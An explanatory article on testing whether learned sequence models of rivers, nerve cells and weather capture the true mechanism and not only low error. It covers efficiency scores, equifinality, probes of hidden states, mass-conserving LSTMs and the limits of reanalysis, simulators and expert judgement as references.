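# Checking whether learned sequence models are right for the right reasons, not only accurate

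## Why low error does not show how a sequence model works

A sequence model takes an ordered series of inputs and predicts what comes next, or the output for each step. Hydrologists use such models to predict river flow from daily weather, and neuroscientists use them to predict the activity of nerve cells. The language models behind chatbots predict the next piece of a text. Developers usually fit a model to one part of a record and judge it by how close its predictions come to the rest. A model can pass that test even if it works quite differently from the process that produced the data. Other tests can detect this by comparing the model with a reference mechanism, which is the process known or believed to have produced the data. Hydrologists have argued about whether accurate models work for the right reasons since at least the 1980s, long before deep networks were used to model rivers.

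### What a sequence model carries forward

A river's flow today depends on last week's rain and last winter's snow, so a model of it needs some way to carry the past forward. A recurrent network does this with a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network recomputes at every step from the new input and the previous list. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2018), in *Rainfall–runoff modelling using Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) networks*, write the basic update as

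h(t) = g(W x(t) + U h(t−1) + b)

where x(t) is the input at step t, h(t) is the hidden state, W and U are tables of learned weights, b is a learned offset and g is a squashing function. Networks of this simple kind retain almost nothing beyond about ten steps. For a catchment, the land that drains to one point on a river, ten days is far too short: where there is snow or groundwater, the delay between rain and flow can reach several years.

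The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second store called the cell state, c(t), and a set of gates, which are learned functions with values between 0 and 1:

c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · c̃(t)

The forget gate f(t) sets how much of each stored number the cell keeps. The input gate i(t) sets how much of the new candidate values c̃(t) is added. A third gate sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state, from which a final layer computes the flow. With f near 1 and i near 0, a number can stay almost unchanged in the cell for hundreds of steps.

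An LSTM updates each number in its memory much as a hydrologist would update the water in a bucket, by taking what was there, subtracting what drained and adding what came in. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) draw the same parallel in *NeuralHydrology*. Conventional river models also compute today's stores of snow, soil water and groundwater from yesterday's stores and today's weather. But a hydrologist specifies those stores and flows in advance, whereas an LSTM learns its own from data, and nothing in the training fixes what any one number represents.

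At each position, a transformer computes a set of weights over earlier positions, called attention, and uses them to combine information from those positions, rather than updating one running state. Its hidden state is spread over many positions and layers. Like an LSTM, it can achieve low error for the wrong reasons. Transformers dominate language modelling, but it is still unclear which kind of network is better for modelling rivers. *From RNNs to Transformers* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared an LSTM with 11 transformer-type models. The LSTM was clearly better at simulating river flow from weather, but attention-based models did better on harder tasks, such as forecasting from past observations alone. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025) reports that a transformer variant slightly outperformed the LSTM on 531 US catchments.

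### Aggregate error

Training and testing usually come down to a single number. The commonest is the mean squared error,

MSE = (1/T) Σ (y(t) − ŷ(t))²

where y(t) is the observed value, ŷ(t) the prediction and T the number of steps. River modellers mostly report the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which sets the squared error against the natural variation of the river:

NSE = 1 − Σ (y(t) − ŷ(t))² / Σ (y(t) − ȳ)²

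Here ȳ is the mean observed flow. A perfect simulation scores 1, a model that predicts ȳ every day scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0. Dividing the numerator and denominator by T turns the fraction into the MSE divided by the variance of the observations, so this score and the MSE rank models identically on any one record. The other standard score, the Kling–Gupta efficiency, combines the correlation between simulated and observed flow with the ratios of their means and spreads. All of these are measures of aggregate error, meaning that each gives a single score that averages the gap between predictions and observations over a whole test set.

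A high score can hide a physical error. In a synthetic experiment, *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted two simple river models to the same daily flow record. One conserved water, while the other sent 15% of its water input to a sink that never appeared in its outputs. The conserving model had an efficiency of 0.97 and the leaky one 0.93, and a widely cited guideline rates anything above 0.75 as very good. A modeller who had built only the leaky model would therefore have no reason for alarm. Fitting probably hid the leak by adjusting some other loss, such as evaporation, since flow data alone cannot separate one kind of missing water from another. Hydrologists call it equifinality when different model structures or parameters fit the same observations equally well.

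### Right answers for the right reasons

In 1986 the hydrologist Klemeš complained in *Dilettantism in hydrology* that people were presenting the easily arranged fit of computer models as proof that the models were sound, and then using them to extrapolate. Kratzert and colleagues cite the same paper for the demand that models "must work well for the right reasons". The wording that became standard comes from James Kirchner's 2006 paper *Getting the right answers for the right reasons*. Hydrologists now cite it when a model fits the data but misrepresents the process, as Li and colleagues do for their leaky example.

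Kirchner, Hooper and colleagues had already proposed a remedy ten years earlier, in *Testing and validating environmental models* (1996). Modellers most often plot the predicted series over the observed one, or predicted values against observed values, and the paper showed that neither plot has much diagnostic power. The remedy was to extract the relationship of interest from the data statistically and test the model directly against it. For a river, the relationship might be how much the flow rises after a given amount of rain, and how many days later. Such a pattern is a process-level signature, something measurable that a given mechanism should produce.

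They also wanted tests that invalid models are unlikely to pass, and warned that even a 10% false positive rate can leave a rational sceptic unconvinced. For example, if a sceptic gives a model a 5% chance of being valid, and the model passes a test that all valid models and 10% of invalid ones pass, the probability that it is valid rises only to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or about 34%. Nobody knows what share of wrong mechanisms can reach an efficiency of 0.9 on a river record, but the leaky bucket suggests that it is not tiny.

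Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, has since applied the idea to LSTMs, comparing networks with real catchments by their impulse responses (how output changes over later steps after a brief change in one input). According to Kirchner, conventional mechanistic models have the same problem, because modellers also fit and test them almost entirely against observed flow.

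### Two inputs that always agree

A toy case makes the logic plain. Suppose the true rule is

y(t) = 0.8 y(t−1) + 0.2 x1(t)

For example, y could be river flow and x1 rain. Each day's flow is four fifths of the previous day's flow plus one fifth of that day's rain. The record also includes a second input, x2, from a rain gauge in the next valley, and its readings always match x1. Someone trains a model on this record, and it learns the same rule but with x2 in place of x1.

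The two rules give exactly the same flow on every day of the record, and both have an MSE of 0 and an efficiency of 1. Holding back half the record for testing does not distinguish them, because the gauge readings match in that half too. Another century of the same kind of data would not distinguish them either.

If both rules start from zero flow and receive one unit of x1 on a single day, with x2 at zero, the true rule gives a flow of 0.2, then 0.16, then 0.128, shrinking by a fifth each day until the whole unit has run off. Under the rival rule, the flow stays at zero.

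| Rule for y(t) | Error on the record | Flow after a unit pulse in x1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 y(t−1) + 0.2 x1(t) (true) | zero | 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 |
| 0.8 y(t−1) + 0.2 x2(t) (rival) | zero | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.8 y(t−1) + 0.1 x1(t) + 0.1 x2(t) | zero | 0.1, 0.08, 0.064 |
| 0.7 y(t−1) + 0.2 x1(t) | above zero | 0.2, 0.14, 0.098 |

Ordinary training would tend to produce the third rule. If both input weights start at the same value, identical inputs change them by identical amounts, so each ends at 0.1. Any two weights that add up to 0.2 fit perfectly, so infinitely many other rules fit as well as the true one. The last rule uses the right input with a slightly wrong rate of decay. Of the four rules, only the true one responds to the pulse more like the river does, yet the last rule has the highest aggregate error.

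Many real inputs, such as temperature and sunshine, are closely but seldom perfectly correlated. The right rule and the wrong one then differ only slightly in error, and measurement noise can easily hide that difference.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

The rival is right about a good deal. It reproduces the record, the number it carries from day to day is the river's flow, and this number decays at the correct rate. Anyone who announces that a model "has learned the process" is making at least four claims at once:

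1. The model predicts well on data like its training data.
2. Its outputs respond correctly when someone changes the inputs.
3. Its hidden state contains the true system's variables. This is state recovery.
4. Those variables evolve by the true system's rule. This is dynamics recovery.

Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, use nearly the same division for networks trained on a simulated nerve cell. They run four tests, and passing one does not count as passing the next. The tests check whether the network predicts accurately, whether the cell's hidden variables can be decoded from it, whether the decoding still works under new experimental protocols, and whether the decoded variables obey the cell's known equations.

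The fourth claim goes well beyond the third. The usual evidence for state recovery is a probe, a simple model fitted after training to read a chosen quantity from the hidden states. For example, a groundwater store might swing smoothly over the year by 10 units either side of its mean, never changing by more than about 0.17 units in a day. If a probe reads it with an error that alternates daily between +0.1 and −0.1, the reading accounts for 99.98% of the store's variance, an excellent fit. Yet the day-to-day change in the reading is wrong by 0.2 units every day, which is more than the real store ever changes in a day.

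Correct responses do not show what a model stores either. For example, a model could keep no running store of flow and instead take a weighted sum of the last hundred days of rain in x1, with weights 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on. It would respond to a pulse almost exactly as the true rule does, though it stores only a list of past rainfall. No single entry in the list is the river's flow, but a weighted sum of the entries gives it almost perfectly.

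### Hidden coordinates are arbitrary

This difficulty is general. If a network stores h = −5y instead of y, the true rule becomes h(t) = 0.8 h(t−1) − x1(t), and the flow is read out as −h/5. The outputs are the same as before for every possible input, but the stored number goes down when it rains. Both versions have the same error, so error gives no basis for choosing between them during training.

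With two variables the disguise gets better. Say a catchment has a fast store that keeps half its water each day and a slow one that keeps nine tenths. A network could track their sum u and their difference v instead. On a dry day these follow

u(t) = 0.7 u(t−1) − 0.2 v(t−1)

v(t) = −0.2 u(t−1) + 0.7 v(t−1)

The sum u + v still halves each day and the difference u − v still loses a tenth, so the change of variables preserves both decay rates. But neither line looks like a draining reservoir, so someone checking the network against the textbook one variable at a time would mark it wrong.

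*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) gives the general condition for two systems to follow the same rule up to renaming: φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x)) for every state x, where f and g are the systems' update rules and φ is a one-to-one relabelling of states. This means that running the first system for a step and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling first and then running the second. Training does not fix a coordinate system, so two networks with qualitatively the same dynamics can have their steady states in different places and their variables in a different order (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*).

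A model can be correct even if its variables don't match those in the textbook equations one by one. A fair comparison can use properties that stay the same when the variables are relabelled, such as the response to inputs or the number and kind of steady states. It can also start by fitting a translation from the hidden state to the physical variables, but a flexible enough translation may supply structure that the network lacks.

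### Whether the mechanism matters

For routine forecasting, there is a decent case that it doesn't matter how a model reaches its predictions. A model that predicted river levels well in years outside its training data has earned some trust for similar years. Switching to a conventional process-based model would not fully solve the problem either. Kratzert and colleagues note that the states and physical parameters in such models are mostly unknown, because much of hydrology takes place underground, where detailed information is rarely available. In their 2018 study of 241 US catchments, an LSTM trained across a region and then tuned to individual catchments outperformed the well-established Sacramento model with its snow routine. And in the toy case, the owner of the rival model is no worse off if the two gauges always agree.

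Low error on a test record cannot show whether a model will stay accurate in conditions the record does not cover. Li and colleagues estimate roughly how little a record covers. If a catchment is described by six quantities, such as rainfall, temperature and soil water, and each is divided into ten ranges, there are a million possible combinations. Forty years of daily data can include at most 1.5% of them. This figure overstates the problem somewhat, since many combinations, such as deep snow in a heatwave, hardly ever occur. But a warming climate pushes rivers into combinations that used to be rare, and the years held back for testing cover the same narrow range of conditions as the training years. Klemeš called this kind of extrapolation indefensible, including the extrapolation of flood frequencies.

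Kirchner (2008), in *Simple models for complex hydrologic behavior*, argues against leaving understanding to scientists and prediction to engineers, because solving practical water problems will itself require better science. That seems too strong for next-day forecasts on a well-measured river, but it is surely right for anyone who asks what would happen if something changed or who treats a trained network as evidence about nature. A scientist who examined the inner workings of the rival model, for example, would conclude that rain in the next valley feeds this river. For models meant to forecast beyond the historical range, Kirchner and colleagues recommended testing against laboratory and field experiments, which can create conditions quite unlike any in the record.

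## What a model's workings can be compared with

To check whether a model works for the right reasons, a researcher needs an independent account of those reasons. For an artificial system, someone wrote the true rule and knows it exactly. Nobody knows the exact rule for a real river or storm, so researchers have to compare the model's workings with a conservation law, a measurement, another model or an expert's opinion. The evidence from a match ranges from weakest, when the reference is a view about what looks plausible, to strongest, when it is a written rule, but the systems with written rules are also the least like nature.

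### Rules that someone wrote

The most reliable reference for a model's workings is an algorithm that researchers have built into the network themselves, for example by setting a transformer's weights so that it counts the letters in a text. Such networks are mainly useful for testing methods that explain networks. A method agrees with the reference if it identifies the components that carry out each step and no others. The reference itself has no error, but these networks may be much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them could still fail on a trained network.

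A simulator is the next best comparison, if the experimenter knows its equations and the model must learn them from data. Zang and colleagues trained a network only on current and voltage from a simulated nerve cell. The network agrees with the simulator if the variables decoded from it follow the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. But these equations are also a model, which Hodgkin and Huxley built from recordings of a squid's giant nerve fibre without being able to observe the mechanism behind the currents. A network that recovers them has therefore learned how the simulator works, which may differ from how real nerve cells work.

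### Conservation of mass

Physical laws hold for real systems as well as simulated ones, but they pin down much less. For a catchment with no pumping and no underground inflow or outflow, the water budget over any period is

P − E − Q = ΔS

where P is precipitation, E is evaporation (including water that plants release), Q is the flow out, and ΔS is the change in the water stored as snow, soil water and groundwater. In their main test of this budget, Li and colleagues run each model on ten years of artificial daily weather. They accept a discrepancy of up to 5% of total precipitation. The 5% is a convention, but it makes little difference here: of the 22 models that reported a discrepancy, the worst was 2.5% off, while the deliberately leaky bucket was 15% off. Any threshold between those values would give the same verdicts.

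Passing this test is weak evidence that a model's mechanism is right. One of the deliberately broken models in the same benchmark sets its storage to whatever value balances the budget, so it passes perfectly even though its stores reach impossible values. Some working models have a milder version of this fault. SUMMA, a process-based model, balanced its overall budget while holding 20.3 mm of water on a plant canopy with a capacity of 2 mm. The test also can't be applied to a model that outputs only river flow, as rainfall–runoff LSTMs usually do, because E and ΔS are missing.

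Conservation of mass is exact, but a catchment's measured water budget may not balance because water can cross its boundary underground, where no one measures it. A model that breaks the apparent balance may therefore predict better, though possibly for the wrong reason. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025) let a simple model add or remove water. In many snowy catchments, the model mostly added water, probably compensating for its lack of a snow store.

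### Measured stores

Much of the data for training river models comes from the CAMELS collections (Catchment Attributes and Meteorology for Large-sample Studies). The original set covers 671 US catchments, with daily weather, measured river flow and fixed attributes such as elevation and soil type. Researchers have since built similar sets for Britain, Chile, Brazil, Australia and Switzerland, among others. CAMELS made it practical to train one network on hundreds of rivers. But it mostly records what enters and leaves a catchment, so checking a store in between, such as soil water, requires other data.

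*Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026) compared a network's internal stores with soil moisture data from NASA's SMAP satellite, using correlation over time, in a snow-dominated watershed. The network had learned from river flow alone. Its fast-draining store correlated more strongly with moisture near the surface, and its slow one with moisture in the root zone, as a hydrologist would hope. In a second version of the network, both stores correlated more strongly with root-zone moisture, so the division depended on details of the design. SMAP senses only about the top 5 cm of soil. The root-zone values come from a land model that uses the satellite's readings, so that half of the comparison was with model estimates rather than direct measurements.

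Sensors in the ground have a different problem: each one samples a tiny patch of soil, while a model usually computes an average over square kilometres. Gruber (2013) estimated the resulting error for more than 1,400 stations around the world with a method called triple collocation. It needs three records x, y and z of the same quantity, for example from a station, a satellite and a model. If their errors are unrelated to each other and to the true value, then

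error variance of x = Var(x) − Cov(x, y) · Cov(x, z) / Cov(y, z)

where Var is the variance of a record and Cov is the covariance of two records. None of the three has to be perfect. The result puts a ceiling on how well any model can score. If a quarter of a station's variance is error, even a perfect model of the surrounding area can explain only 75% of the station's record, and someone who took the station as truth would blame the model for the rest.

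### Reanalysis

Because measurements are so patchy, researchers often use a reanalysis instead, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The model makes a short forecast, a correction step adjusts it towards the observations from that period, and the next forecast starts from the corrected state. Repeating this over decades of observations gives complete maps of the atmosphere. Where there were few instruments, though, the values come mostly from the model.

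The most widely used reanalysis is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It goes back to 1940 and has a grid spacing of about 31 km, and most leading AI weather models were trained on it. According to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026), its successor, ERA6, will have a 14 km grid, and the first data should appear towards the end of 2027.

Comparing a model's maps with ERA5's is a reasonable test for large-scale weather. It can be badly misleading for intense storms, because a forecast can match ERA5 exactly and still describe a far weaker storm than the real one. Forecasters judge a tropical cyclone's strength partly by its central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) studied seven cyclones that intensified rapidly, including Haiyan and Patricia. ERA5's minimum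 pressure was more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements. When Gu and Last scored GraphCast, Google DeepMind's learned weather model, against ERA5, its median error in central pressure was only about 6 hPa, several times smaller than ERA5's own error.

Gu and Last attribute the gap to ERA5's coarse grid, which smooths out a storm's small, deep core. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Japanese reanalysis JRA-3Q has an even coarser grid but represents cyclone intensity better, as Han, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) found in *Improvements in Tropical Cyclone Representation in JRA-3Q over ERA5*. For 1979–2024, their tracking program found 90% of recorded cyclones in JRA-3Q and 78% in ERA5. False alarms made up 6% of its detections in JRA-3Q and 11% in ERA5.

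Part of the advantage probably comes from the artificial vortices that JRA-3Q's developers insert where historical records show a cyclone. This makes the comparison somewhat circular, because the same archive supplies both the vortices and the list of storms to look for. But the vortices don't explain the lower rate of false alarms, and Han and colleagues conclude that the underlying model is also less biased. Even JRA-3Q underestimates the strongest storms.

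For cyclone intensity, the better reference is the archive, which compiles weather agencies' best estimates of each storm's track and strength. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, uses it as ground truth. But agencies probably missed some storms before satellites, so some apparent false alarms from those years may have been real cyclones.

A reanalysis can also break physical laws, because the correction step changes the moisture in the air without matching rain or evaporation. *ACE2* (2024) found mismatches in ERA5's global moisture budget of up to about 0.5 mm a day at some time steps, against average global rainfall of about 3 mm a day. Averaged over time, the mismatch is below 0.005 mm a day, which a climate study might safely ignore. But ERA5 would be a poor standard for checking whether a learned model conserves water from one time step to the next.

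When observations barely constrain a variable, a reanalysis of it is little more than another model's output. In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) looked for a representation of soil moisture inside an LSTM trained on 669 British catchments. Their main reference was ERA5-Land, which computes soil moisture from ERA5's weather data without using any soil moisture observations. They acknowledged this and also compared their results with a satellite-based product, which covers only the top few centimetres of soil. Strictly speaking, a match with ERA5-Land shows only that two models turn similar weather into similar soil moisture.

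### How far process-based models disagree

A 2023 comparison of eight global water models makes it hard to defend treating a conventional water model as the truth just because its stores have physical names. Hydrologists gave all eight models the same climate data and averaged the results over 1975–2004 for each cell of a global grid. They looked at how evaporation, runoff and groundwater recharge (water that seeps down to replenish groundwater) varied with precipitation and net radiation across four types of climate, rather than scoring each place separately. They then compared these relationships with observations, estimates derived from observations and a standard theoretical curve.

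The models disagreed a great deal. In wet, warm regions, evaporation levels off once energy rather than water limits it, and the models' values for that limit differed by up to about 400 mm a year. They disagreed even more about recharge. In dry, warm regions, some models produced almost no recharge even where more than 1,000 mm of precipitation fell in a year, while others produced over 200 mm. The outlier changed from place to place, so there was no single bad model to exclude.

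The models probably did worst on recharge because it is the least understood of the three processes and there are few measurements to correct them. In the two recharge datasets the hydrologists used, 97% and 92% of the measurements come from dry, warm regions. Elsewhere modellers rely mostly on their own assumptions about soil and geology. Two of the eight models calculate recharge the same way, and their correlations between precipitation and recharge were almost identical, which suggests that the method affects these correlations. If someone used one of these models to test an LSTM's groundwater store, the outcome of the test could depend on which model they picked.

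The benchmark by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Conventional models passed 76% of the physics tests that applied to them, and AI-based models passed 74%. In one test, where people withdrew 380 mm of water for irrigation over ten years, 20 of the 27 models tested showed no change in any part of their water budget.

### The scale problem

Process-based models use equations from physics, but scientists often established those equations in a laboratory or on a field plot. Darcy's law, which relates the flow of water through the ground to differences in pressure and height, comes from experiments in the 1850s with columns of sand. A catchment is far more uneven than a column of sand, so an equation that holds at every point in a catchment can still be wrong for the catchment as a whole.

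Suppose soil drains at a rate of s³, where s is its wetness on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of a hillslope has a wetness of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The true average drainage rate is (0.008 + 0.512) / 2 = 0.26. A model that uses only the average wetness, 0.5, computes 0.125, less than half the true rate. A modeller can fix this by fitting a correction factor of about 2.1. But if the wetter half later dries to 0.4, the correct factor falls to about 1.3, so no single factor is right for both conditions.

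Real soil has cracks and root channels that carry water quickly and that a small sample can miss. Kirchner (2006) argued that the equations governing a hillslope or a catchment may look different from those describing the small-scale physics. If so, an LSTM whose hidden state doesn't follow the textbook soil equation could be closer to the truth than the equation is. It could also be wrong, and comparing it with the equation can't show which.

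### Expert judgement

When nothing else is available, researchers can compare a model's responses with what experts expect. In *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024) set out how river flow should respond to 10% more precipitation or to 1 °C of warming. They compared only the sign and seasonal pattern of the response, because the experts could not say how large it should be. In low-lying, warm catchments, the experts expected warming to reduce the flow because more water would evaporate. Two conventional models also predicted less flow, but an LSTM trained on all 671 US CAMELS catchments often predicted more, especially during floods.

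The conventional models embody much the same expert knowledge, so this three-to-one split shouldn't be counted as three independent judgments against one. Reichert and colleagues also warn that gaps in the experts' understanding may bias them. Here the experts were probably right, because an LSTM trained only on the lowest-lying catchments mostly gave the response they expected.

| Reference | What a match can show | What it cannot show |
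|---|---|---|
| Algorithm written into a network | An explanation method finds the mechanism that is there | That the method works on trained networks |
| Simulator with known equations | The model recovered the simulator's rule | That nature follows that rule |
| Conservation law | The model's budget balances | Which of many possible mechanisms it uses |
| Measured store | The hidden state tracks a real quantity | That it changes by the right rule |
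| Reanalysis or other model output | The model resembles another reconstruction | That the two don't share an error |
| Expert judgement | The response goes in a plausible direction | Its correct size, or that the experts are right |

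## Hidden states compared with measured quantities

A rainfall–runoff network learns only from weather and river flow. If its hidden state still tracks the snow or soil water in the catchment, that is some evidence that it works the way the catchment does. Such matches are fairly easy to find, but it is harder to rule out simpler explanations, such as that any running record of the weather would have matched just as well.

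### Fitting a probe

Researchers first train the network as usual and then freeze it, so that its weights can no longer change. They run it over a weather record and save the hidden state at every step. They pair each saved state with a quantity the network never received, such as that day's soil moisture, and fit a simple regression from one to the other. A linear probe has the form

ŝ(t) = w · h(t) + b

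where h(t) is the saved hidden state, ŝ(t) is the estimate of the quantity, and the weights w and offset b are the only numbers fitted. For LSTMs, hydrologists usually read the cell state c(t) instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for explaining networks, gives a slightly more general formula that passes the result through a further function. This allows a probe to predict categories, such as whether a word is a noun.

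The last step is to score the probe on data not used to fit it. Randomly chosen days make a poor test set because soil moisture changes little from one day to the next, so nearly every test day closely resembles a day used for fitting. It is better to hold out whole years and whole catchments. Success in new catchments would also show that the network stores the quantity in the same way across catchments.

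### Snow cells

Hydrologists were matching parts of neural networks to water processes before they used LSTMs. According to Lees and colleagues, Wilby and colleagues found in 2003 that nodes in a simple feed-forward network for predicting river flow corresponded to quick flow, baseflow (the slow supply, mainly from groundwater) and soil saturation. Kratzert and colleagues applied the idea to LSTMs. They noticed interpretable cells by eye in 2018, and in 2019 they correlated single cells with water stores but did not yet fit a probe. They trained a separate ten-cell LSTM for each of two US catchments, one where 56% of precipitation fell at temperatures below freezing and one with no snow. The networks reached efficiencies of 0.76 and 0.72 on the test years. The CAMELS dataset has no measurements of snow or soil water for these catchments, so they compared the cells with stores simulated by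 the Sacramento model and its snow routine.

Several cells in the snowy catchment correlated well with the simulated snow, and several in both catchments correlated with the simulated soil stores. Kratzert and colleagues displayed every correlation above 0.5, a threshold that quantities with a yearly cycle can easily pass. If two quantities follow sine waves over the year and one lags the other by d days, their correlation is cos(2πd/365). A one-month lag gives 0.87, and a two-month lag still gives 0.5. With ten cells, it would be surprising if none rose and fell at roughly the right time of year.

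Kratzert and colleagues found better evidence by examining which inputs changed the value of the cell that best tracked snow. They used integrated gradients, a method that shifts the inputs in small steps from a baseline to their real values and adds up each input's effect along the way. In their example, precipitation raised the cell's value and sunshine lowered it, and both mattered only at temperatures around or below freezing. The same method showed that the predicted flow depended on the previous 10 to 20 days of weather in summer and the previous 140 to 150 days during snowmelt, which reaches back to the start of winter.

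The cells matched the simulated groundwater store much better in the snow-free catchment, although groundwater supplies a smaller share of the flow there (44%, compared with 66% in the snowy one). Kratzert and colleagues could not explain this.

### One probe for 669 catchments

Because an LSTM can spread one store over many cells, Lees and colleagues fitted probes to all 64 cells of their British LSTM at once. To their knowledge, nobody had used probes on a hydrological LSTM before. The network's inputs were daily precipitation, temperature and potential evaporation, plus 21 fixed attributes of each catchment. The targets were ERA5-Land's snow depth and its soil moisture in four layers. For each soil layer, one set of weights had to serve all 669 catchments. The fitting procedure minimised

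(1/2n) Σ (ŝ − s)² + 0.15 Σ |w| + 0.425 Σ w²

where s is the target value and n the number of samples. The two penalty terms push uninformative weights to zero and share the load among cells that carry the same information.

As a check, Lees and colleagues refitted the probes after pairing each catchment's soil moisture with the cell states of a different catchment, and again after shifting the data by 180 days. The median correlations were:

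| Soil layer | Correct pairing | Another catchment's states | Shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The main results in the same paper are slightly lower for three of the layers (0.85 for the top layer and 0.77 for the deepest).

Lees and colleagues correctly conclude that the information in the cell states is specific to the place and time, but the middle column deserves more attention than the drop from the first. Cell states from a catchment elsewhere in Britain still have a correlation of 0.72 with the top layer. They account for about 52% of the variance, compared with 77% for cell states from the right catchment. Much of the headline score therefore comes from the season and from weather that covers most of the country.

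The half-year shift is also a weaker control for season than it looks, because it inverts a yearly cycle, and a refitted probe can undo the inversion by reversing the signs of its weights. A more direct check would test how well the average soil moisture for each date predicts the actual value.

Lees and colleagues had to treat snow separately, because only 33 of the 669 catchments get more than 5% of their precipitation as snow. When they fitted a snow probe to all 669, every weight went to zero. A probe fitted to only those 33 reached a median correlation of 0.84. They equate this with 84% of the variance, but the variance explained is the square of the correlation, which is 71%.

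The soil probes tracked changes in wetness well but missed each catchment's average wetness. Adding the catchment's identity as an input largely fixed this, but the improvement is not evidence about the LSTM, because the probe had gained one adjustable number per catchment in which to store the average. A small neural network used as a probe also fixed most of the problem from the cell states alone, which suggests that they do contain the averages in a less direct form.

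The median correlation fell to 0.64 against the satellite-based soil moisture product. The satellite product and ERA5-Land correlate at only 0.50 with each other, less than the fitted probes correlate with either, so the LSTM is unlikely to be the only reason for the lower score.

The reported soil scores are for the training period. Overfitting probably didn't inflate them much, because each probe has only 65 adjustable numbers and the data cover hundreds of catchments. But Lees and colleagues left the test on unseen catchments to future work, so we don't know whether the same weights would work elsewhere. They conclude that the LSTM gets "the right results for physically plausible reasons". The evidence supports only the narrower claim that its cell states contain enough information to estimate soil moisture and snow, which is at most state recovery rather than dynamics recovery.

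### Networks that conserve water

Instead of searching an ordinary LSTM for water stores, a designer can require its cells to be water stores. *MC-LSTM* (2021) introduced a mass-conserving version in which the gates can only divide up water, never create or destroy it:

Σ c(t) = Σ c(t−1) + P(t) − Σ q(t)

The sums run over all cells, P is precipitation, and q is the water each cell releases, either to the river or to an outlet for losses such as evaporation. The network's river-flow predictions were slightly less accurate than a standard LSTM's. In one catchment, the sum of four cells correlated at 0.8 or more with the snow in a conventional snow model, although the network had never received snow data.

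In *Interpreting LSTM and MC-LSTM internal states with hydrological physics*, González Planet and Juez (2026) compared a standard LSTM with a mass-conserving one in four snowmelt-fed catchments in the central Spanish Pyrenees. The mass-conserving network kept its water volumes consistent, while the standard LSTM's simulated volumes differed substantially from the observed ones. They then used wavelets, which split a series into fluctuations of different lengths, to look for cells corresponding to snow and evaporation. The snow cells had correlations above 0.5 with independent snow data in all four catchments. The evaporation cells varied about as much as the reference data, but at the wrong times, so the correlation was low.

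These cells also contributed little to the predicted flow. González Planet and Juez interpret this as a sign that the cells represent water lost to the air, though unused cells would also contribute little. They report the snow and evaporation matches only for the mass-conserving network, so the comparison shows that conserving water improves the volumes, but not that it makes cells easier to interpret. Kratzert and colleagues had already found snow cells in an ordinary LSTM.

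*Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* found a much worse match with snow in its Colorado watershed. The network's stores correlated with soil moisture at up to 0.8 but only weakly with the snowpack. The flow through its loss outlet peaked around February, when snow was still building up, and nearly stopped in summer, when evaporation should be highest. Much of the winter's snow therefore left the network as a "loss". A second version, which could create water, did so in May and June, when the missing snow should have been melting. It also predicted river flow better, with an efficiency of 0.81 at the watershed outlet, compared with 0.76 for the first version.

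Short training examples may be part of the cause. The stricter network learned from 60 days of weather at a time, starting from empty stores, so it could not carry December's snow through to May. But the second version learned from 180 days at a time and was no better at storing snow, so longer examples alone were not enough.

*Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly that conserving water doesn't determine what a model's store represents. Its model, LandWM, learned to predict satellite signals over the US Southern Great Plains from rainfall and other weather data. LandWM conserves water, and physical formulas connect its surface store to the signals. The model never received soil moisture data, yet in a year held out of training, its surface store had a median correlation of 0.82 with soil moisture sensors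 at 28 ground stations. Li, Qi and colleagues then replaced the physical formulas with a neural network and kept the water balance. The model predicted satellite signals as well as before, but the store's correlation with the sensors dropped to 0.32. A probe fitted to the whole hidden state still reached 0.81, so the soil moisture information was still in the network but no longer in the surface store.

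### HydroLSTM

With 64 or more cells, a network offers a great many combinations to search through. De la Fuente, Ehsani and colleagues (2024), in *Toward interpretable LSTM-based modeling of hydrological systems*, tried to get by with one. In a standard LSTM, the gates respond to the current day's weather and the previous output. In their HydroLSTM, each gate uses a long stretch of past weather directly. The forget gate, for instance, is

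f(t) = σ( Σ W(τ, j) x(t−τ, j) + U h(t−1) + b )

where x(t−τ, j) is input j from τ days earlier, the sum runs over all inputs and delays, and σ squashes the result to between 0 and 1. The cell state also runs continuously through the whole record, like the stores in a conventional river model, rather than restarting from zero for each prediction.

In tests on ten US catchments, HydroLSTM usually needed only one cell for good predictions. A standard LSTM needed more than one cell to match it in nine of the catchments, and sometimes needed 16. HydroLSTM's learned weights also made hydrological sense. On California's Eel River, where recent rain dominates the flow, the largest weights were on the current day's precipitation. In a snowmelt-fed Colorado catchment, the weights on potential evaporation stayed high for 10 to 20 days. Potential evaporation depends strongly on temperature, so this probably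 reflects the warm spell needed to start melting the snow.

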